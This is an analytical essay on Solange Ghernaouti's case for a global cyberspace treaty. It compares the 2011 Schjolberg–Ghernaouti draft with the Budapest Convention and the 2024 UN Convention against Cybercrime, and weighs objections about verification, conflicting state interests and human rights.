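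Large technology companies also had resources that many governments lacked. Nye reports that Microsoft, Apple and Google had combined revenues of $115 billion in 2009 and more than 150,000 employees. Google accused hackers in China of trying to steal its source code and of breaking into activists' email accounts, and its decision to stop censoring searches became a dispute between the American and Chinese governments. Although Google could embarrass China, it had no power to change Chinese law.

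*Cyberpower* came out too early to deal with the Snowden disclosures of June 2013. Snowden's documents revealed a vast surveillance programme run by the US National Security Agency with the cooperation of numerous companies (Banta, 2020, *International Cyberpolitics*). The disclosures strengthened Ghernaouti's warning that others could misuse personal data. They also showed that treating states and companies as separate competitors for cyberpower can be misleading, since data that a company gathers to sell advertising may end up with an intelligence agency.

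Ghernaouti has since put more emphasis on this concentration of power. In her 2023 slides, *Cybersécurité & Intelligence artificielle*, she asks who controls computing power and data collection. She describes a network "confiscated" from its users and warns of the "yoke" of the large online platforms. She also asks whether AI itself confiscates people's capacity to speak, create and decide for themselves.

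The slides pose these questions without arguing for an answer, and phrases such as "digital slavery" are too sweeping to be of much use. But they improve on the 2011 article in how they use the French military term *force de frappe*, or strike force. In 2011 Ghernaouti used it for what China might gain from its hundreds of millions of internet users. In 2023 she applied it to computing power, which a few companies can own and a government can try to control.

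## The case for an international cyberspace treaty

*We need a Cyberspace Treaty*, an article Ghernaouti-Hélie published in July 2010, gives the clearest version of the case for the treaty at the end of *Cyberpower*.

Ghernaouti calls cyberspace the fifth "common space", after land, sea, air and outer space, and says that it needs cooperation and law among all nations as the others do. Criminals work across borders there, and states and companies fight over the same networks. She argues that regional and bilateral agreements "will not be enough" and that the United Nations should adopt a treaty defining acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. She expects the treaty to deter attacks, and the negotiations to help richer and poorer countries agree on what counts as cybercrime or cyberterrorism.

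The argument for a treaty is strongest for crime, because agreements among European states don't apply in the "digital paradises" where fraudsters can work freely. A world treaty could oblige such a country to outlaw fraud, but only if that country joined, and a government that gains from sheltering hackers has little reason to join.

The comparison with the sea and outer space is weaker, because no state owns the high seas or the Moon, while every server and most cables are on some state's territory. But Ghernaouti doesn't really need it, because harm that crosses borders is a good enough reason for common rules.

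Ghernaouti suggested that the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, consider drafting the treaty. She said the treaty should treat serious attacks on peace and security as crimes under international law, even in countries whose own law doesn't punish them.

### The 2011 draft

A year later Schjolberg and Ghernaouti-Hélie published a draft with 23 articles. Schjolberg, the Norwegian judge, had chaired the High-Level Experts Group. Ghernaouti's name appears on the part on cybersecurity measures, so Schjolberg probably did most of the legal drafting.

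Articles 2 to 9 repeat the core of the Budapest Convention almost word for word. They oblige each country to punish unauthorised access to computers, interception of data, damage to data, disruption of systems, dealing in hacking tools, computer forgery, computer fraud and child sexual abuse images. They also keep the convention's options, such as allowing a country to punish unauthorised access only when the intruder got past a security measure.

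The draft departs from the convention in two notable ways. It leaves out the offence of copyright infringement, and it lets each country define terms such as "computer system" in its own law, whereas the convention defines them for everyone. The second change suits countries with different legal traditions, but it could defeat the purpose of a common treaty. If only one of two countries counts a phone as a computer system, breaking into a phone may be a crime only there.

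Schjolberg and Ghernaouti-Hélie give two reasons for not simply asking every state to join the Budapest Convention. One is that most other regions saw it as European. Only 30 states had ratified it by January 2011, and Russia had not signed it. This reason is much weaker now. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties, including Fiji, Rwanda and New Zealand, which have all joined since 2024.

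Their other reason is that the convention reflects the crimes of the late 1990s and doesn't name newer ones such as phishing, botnets and identity theft. This is only partly persuasive, since someone who builds a botnet already commits illegal access on every infected computer. They answer that courts should convict people of exactly what they did, without stretching older provisions to fit. Clear offences give people fair warning, but a law that names particular techniques goes out of date sooner.

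The draft adds four offences. Article 10 covers identity theft, which includes using someone else's identity to gain money or to cause another person a loss of property or "inconvenience". The word "inconvenience" makes the offence very broad, so a pupil who opened an account in a teacher's name to annoy the teacher might be guilty of it.

Article 11 deals with attacks that disable critical communications and information infrastructure and seriously disturb, for example, public health or banking. Article 5 already covers disrupting a computer system, but the new offence distinguishes an attack on a hospital network from one on a shop's website. Article 11 leaves the penalty to national law.

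Under Article 12, countries must punish public provocation to commit terrorism, and recruitment and training for it, whether or not a computer is involved. The wording follows a 2005 Council of Europe convention on terrorism. A message can count as provocation "whether or not directly advocating terrorist offences", provided its author intends to incite such an offence and it creates a danger that somebody will commit one. The draft doesn't define a terrorist offence, so a government that calls its opponents terrorists could use the article against them.

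Article 13, on preparatory acts, covers preparing a tool or condition "especially suitable to commit a cybercrime". Security engineers also write such tools, such as programs that try thousands of passwords to find weak ones. Article 6, on hacking tools, protects these engineers by requiring criminal intent and exempting authorised testing. Article 13 does neither, so an honest engineer would have to rely on the words "without right" for protection.

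The next articles let investigators search computers, record who is communicating with whom, order a company to preserve data for up to 90 days and, in serious cases, intercept messages. Most of these powers apply to any crime that leaves electronic evidence, which can include burglaries.

Article 15's safeguards require each country to protect human rights, including those in the European convention of 1950 and the UN covenant of 1966, and to use the powers proportionately. Where appropriate, a judge or another independent body must supervise their use, and the law must limit their scope and duration. The weakness is that each country provides these safeguards through its own law, so a country whose judges approved every police request could still claim to comply.

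Ghernaouti's part of the book is more cautious about such powers. She warns that the internet allows surveillance on a very large scale, and writes that "it is also necessary to know who controls" cybersecurity. She also doubts that a single global response could meet specific local needs, which is surprising in a proposal for a global treaty.

The draft also leaves out much of what she had asked for in 2010. She had wanted rules for conflict as well as crime, and a protocol to commit countries to national cybersecurity programmes. Although its title includes the word "cybersecurity", the draft is a criminal-law treaty, and none of its 23 articles obliges a government to secure its networks or restricts its armed forces.

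### A court and an agency

The University of Lausanne's record of the book, under the title *A Global Protocol on Cybersecurity and Cybercrime* (2011), mentions a further proposal that the most serious cybercrimes could come under the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide. This would fill a gap in the draft. The preface calls for crimes under international law that apply regardless of national law, but the articles would only require each country to change its own law. An international court could try a hacker whose government refused to prosecute.

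The court would still need the suspect and the evidence, though, and the same government would probably control both. China, Russia and the United States aren't members of the court, which makes it poorly suited to dealing with attacks by the leading cyber powers.

In October 2011 Ghernaouti proposed a more practical idea, an organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency to promote the safe and peaceful use of information technology. Some people were proposing a treaty against the spread of cyberweapons, modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. She replied that the nuclear treaty, though essential, had not helped prevent the Fukushima disaster that March, because the disaster was not an act of war, but that the atomic agency could coordinate the response and work on prevention.

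Such a body could be useful even when nobody knows who launched an attack. If malicious software shut down a power station in one country, the agency could warn operators of the same equipment elsewhere and help them repair it. Ghernaouti doesn't say whether it should also inspect countries for weapons, as the atomic agency inspects nuclear sites, and that would be much harder.

### Objections to a global treaty

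The American law professor Jack Goldsmith set out the main objections in *Cybersecurity Treaties: A Skeptical View*, a 2011 essay for Stanford University's Hoover Institution. He argued that nations have fundamentally different interests in regulating electronic communications, that the United States would have to accept deep constraints to get anything in return, and that nobody could verify compliance. He was writing about a treaty that "purports to constrain governments", so his objections apply more to Ghernaouti's 2010 article than to the 2011 draft, which mostly constrains individuals.

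His point about interests is strong. A government that values free speech may want to ban hacking without restricting opinions, while an authoritarian one may consider a critical website a greater threat than a virus. Ghernaouti would reply that countries reach a common understanding by negotiating. That is plausible for fraud and illegal access, on which 30 states had already ratified a text, but much less so for political speech, because the governments already understand each other well enough and want different things.

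The constraints a treaty would place on the United States matter less to other countries. *The International Governance Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rosenzweig, 2012) cites Goldsmith's view that the United States should protect its interests and freedom of action. The Obama administration preferred to develop shared norms with other countries. For a small state that can't match American capabilities, limits on American action could be a reason to want a treaty.

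Verification is the hardest problem for any limit on weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* divides it into measuring a state's arsenal and monitoring it afterwards. Inspectors can count missile silos, but attack software fits on a memory stick and its owner can copy it in seconds. Opinio Juris' *A Cybersecurity Treaty?* (2011), a post on an international-law blog, adds that such conditions put states that take a treaty seriously at a disadvantage to those that negotiate in public while secretly preparing to break it.

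*Challenges in Monitoring Cyberarms Compliance* suggests that a treaty could regulate how cyberweapons are used rather than count them, for example by allowing them only in response to a cyberattack. It could also oblige countries to police their own hackers, so that a government can't shift the blame onto them. The first rule is hard to enforce because it's hard to establish who launched an attack, but the second is easier to check. If Norway asks another country for a suspect's records and gets no answer for a year, that country has clearly failed to cooperate, whoever ordered the attack. So although the difficulty of verification is a good argument against cyber arms control, it's a fairly poor one against a treaty on police cooperation.

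Another objection is that companies can act sooner than governments. The EastWest Institute's *Protecting the Digital Economy* (2011) describes a summit of more than 400 experts and officials in Dallas in May 2010. The institute's chief technology officer, Karl Rauscher, left favouring voluntary agreements and private-sector leadership over "cumbersome regulations". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Private sector initiative, not global treaty, is the best cybersecurity strategy*, the institute warned in its report that a treaty could take years because many states are not ready for one "and perhaps never will be".

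The warning about time was right, as the UN didn't adopt a cybercrime treaty until almost 14 years later. But the same report conceded that companies had no incentive to build security into network equipment, which is a serious problem for a strategy that relies on them to do so voluntarily. Private standards also can't authorise arrests or extraditions. The two approaches are compatible, and Schjolberg himself chaired the institute's working group on cybercrime.

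The danger to rights is harder to answer, because it grows with a treaty's success. If 150 countries must help one another investigate a vaguely defined offence, any of their governments can ask the others to help pursue its critics. Safeguards like those in Article 15 work only where courts are independent. A short, precise list of offences would protect rights better, but Articles 12 and 13 of the draft don't provide one.

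### From the draft to the UN convention

In December 2019, the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 30 abstentions, to begin work on a cybercrime treaty. Russia provided the original impetus, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026).

In *A Proposal for a United Nations Convention on Cybercrime*, a contribution to the negotiations, Schjolberg (2023) put Budapest Convention wording into the articles on hacking, forgery, fraud, copyright and child abuse images in the negotiators' draft of November 2022. He kept the negotiators' offences on "extremism" and on calls for "subversive or armed activities", which were far wider than anything in the 2011 draft. Under his revised article on sovereignty, a state is "free to conduct cyber activities in its international relations" unless international law forbids it. Ghernaouti had wanted a treaty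 to settle what states may do, but this wording leaves the question to whatever other rules exist.

The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. It opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, and 72 states signed at the start, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. By 4 December 2026, according to Propp, 96 had signed, including Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and two-thirds of the European Union's members, but not the United States.

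The convention enters into force 90 days after the 40th ratification, and a signature alone doesn't count as ratification. Verdragenbank's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists only three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. No country therefore has a legal duty to apply the convention yet.

All three have refused to let the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, settle disagreements about the convention. Qatar has also rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, citing Islamic law, its legislation and its values. Even a treaty with global membership can therefore leave large differences between its members.

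The convention resembles the 2011 draft in its core offences and differs from it in most of the additions.

| Subject | 2011 draft | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, forgery and fraud | Articles 2–8 | Articles 7–13, with similar offences |
| Child sexual abuse images | Article 9 | Article 14; grooming in Article 15 |
| Sharing intimate images without consent | No offence | Article 16 |
| Identity theft | Separate offence | No separate offence |
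| Attacks on critical infrastructure | Separate offence | Optional ground for a heavier penalty |
| Terrorism | Provocation, recruitment and training | No separate offences |
| Preparatory acts | Required, with a partial opt-out | Optional |
| Safeguards | National law, human rights treaties, proportionality | National law, international human rights law, proportionality |
| Police cooperation | A general duty | Detailed rules and a 24-hour contact network |
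| International courts | Criminal court proposed for the gravest offences | Court of Justice for disputes between states, with an opt-out |
| Limits on states' own cyberattacks | None | None |

The 2011 draft and the UN convention both drew on the Budapest Convention, so their similarities don't show that the draft or *Cyberpower* influenced the negotiators. Under its reservations, for example, Azerbaijan will punish illegal access only if the intruder broke a security measure with dishonest or criminal intent, and damage to data only if the harm was serious. The UN convention allows both restrictions, as did the 2011 draft and the Budapest Convention before it.

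The contact network is probably the most important difference in practice, because it could speed up the slow requests between police forces that Ghernaouti complained about in 2006. Gulf Today's *65 countries sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime* (2025) also calls the convention the first international treaty to recognise sharing intimate images without consent as an offence.

The convention leaves out terrorism, which makes it narrower than Russia wanted. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism,' 'subversion'* reports that the Russian government plans to ratify it with reservations. The dispute over content isn't finished, because the General Assembly also asked for negotiations on an additional protocol that could create more offences. The first session is due to run from 18 to 29 January 2027.

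Anjum and Abdalla (2026) describe the early proposals for the protocol in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* China wants to add terrorism, online gambling and the deliberate spreading of false information with AI. Russia's list includes extremism, public disorder and offences about "historical content", plus a catch-all clause for other harmful acts. The United Kingdom asks first whether the convention is insufficient and whether other treaties leave a real gap. The United States calls the discussion premature because nobody has yet tested the convention, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*.

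The British test is sensible, and most of the 2011 additions would probably fail it. Existing offences already cover much identity fraud and most attacks on infrastructure, and other treaties deal with terrorism. The talks also support Goldsmith's point about clashing interests. Governments agreed on hacking and fraud but began arguing about speech again before the agreement took effect.

### What governs states

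The convention doesn't regulate how governments behave online. CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime* reports that the chair of the negotiations described it as a criminal-justice instrument, which prohibits acts by individuals. An officer who breaks into a foreign power grid may commit a crime under the victim country's law, but the convention doesn't limit the government that gave the order.

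Governments rely on general international law in cyberconflict, such as the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, and on voluntary norms. In 2011 Ghernaouti considered the existing treaties on war unsuited to cyberconflict. Since then UN members have mostly discussed how to apply the old rules and have not written a new treaty for it.

These discussions now have a permanent forum. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), covers its first full meeting, held in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. Delegates discussed threats, voluntary norms, international law, help for countries with weaker defences, and a directory of officials whom other governments can contact. If an attack seems to come from a neighbouring country, calling the right official there could prevent a mistaken reprisal.

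This is close to the common understanding that Ghernaouti hoped a treaty would bring, and it has come about without one. However, the forum has no court to try cases or inspectors to establish what happened when a government attacks another country's hospitals in peacetime, even though such an attack may break international law as well as a voluntary norm.
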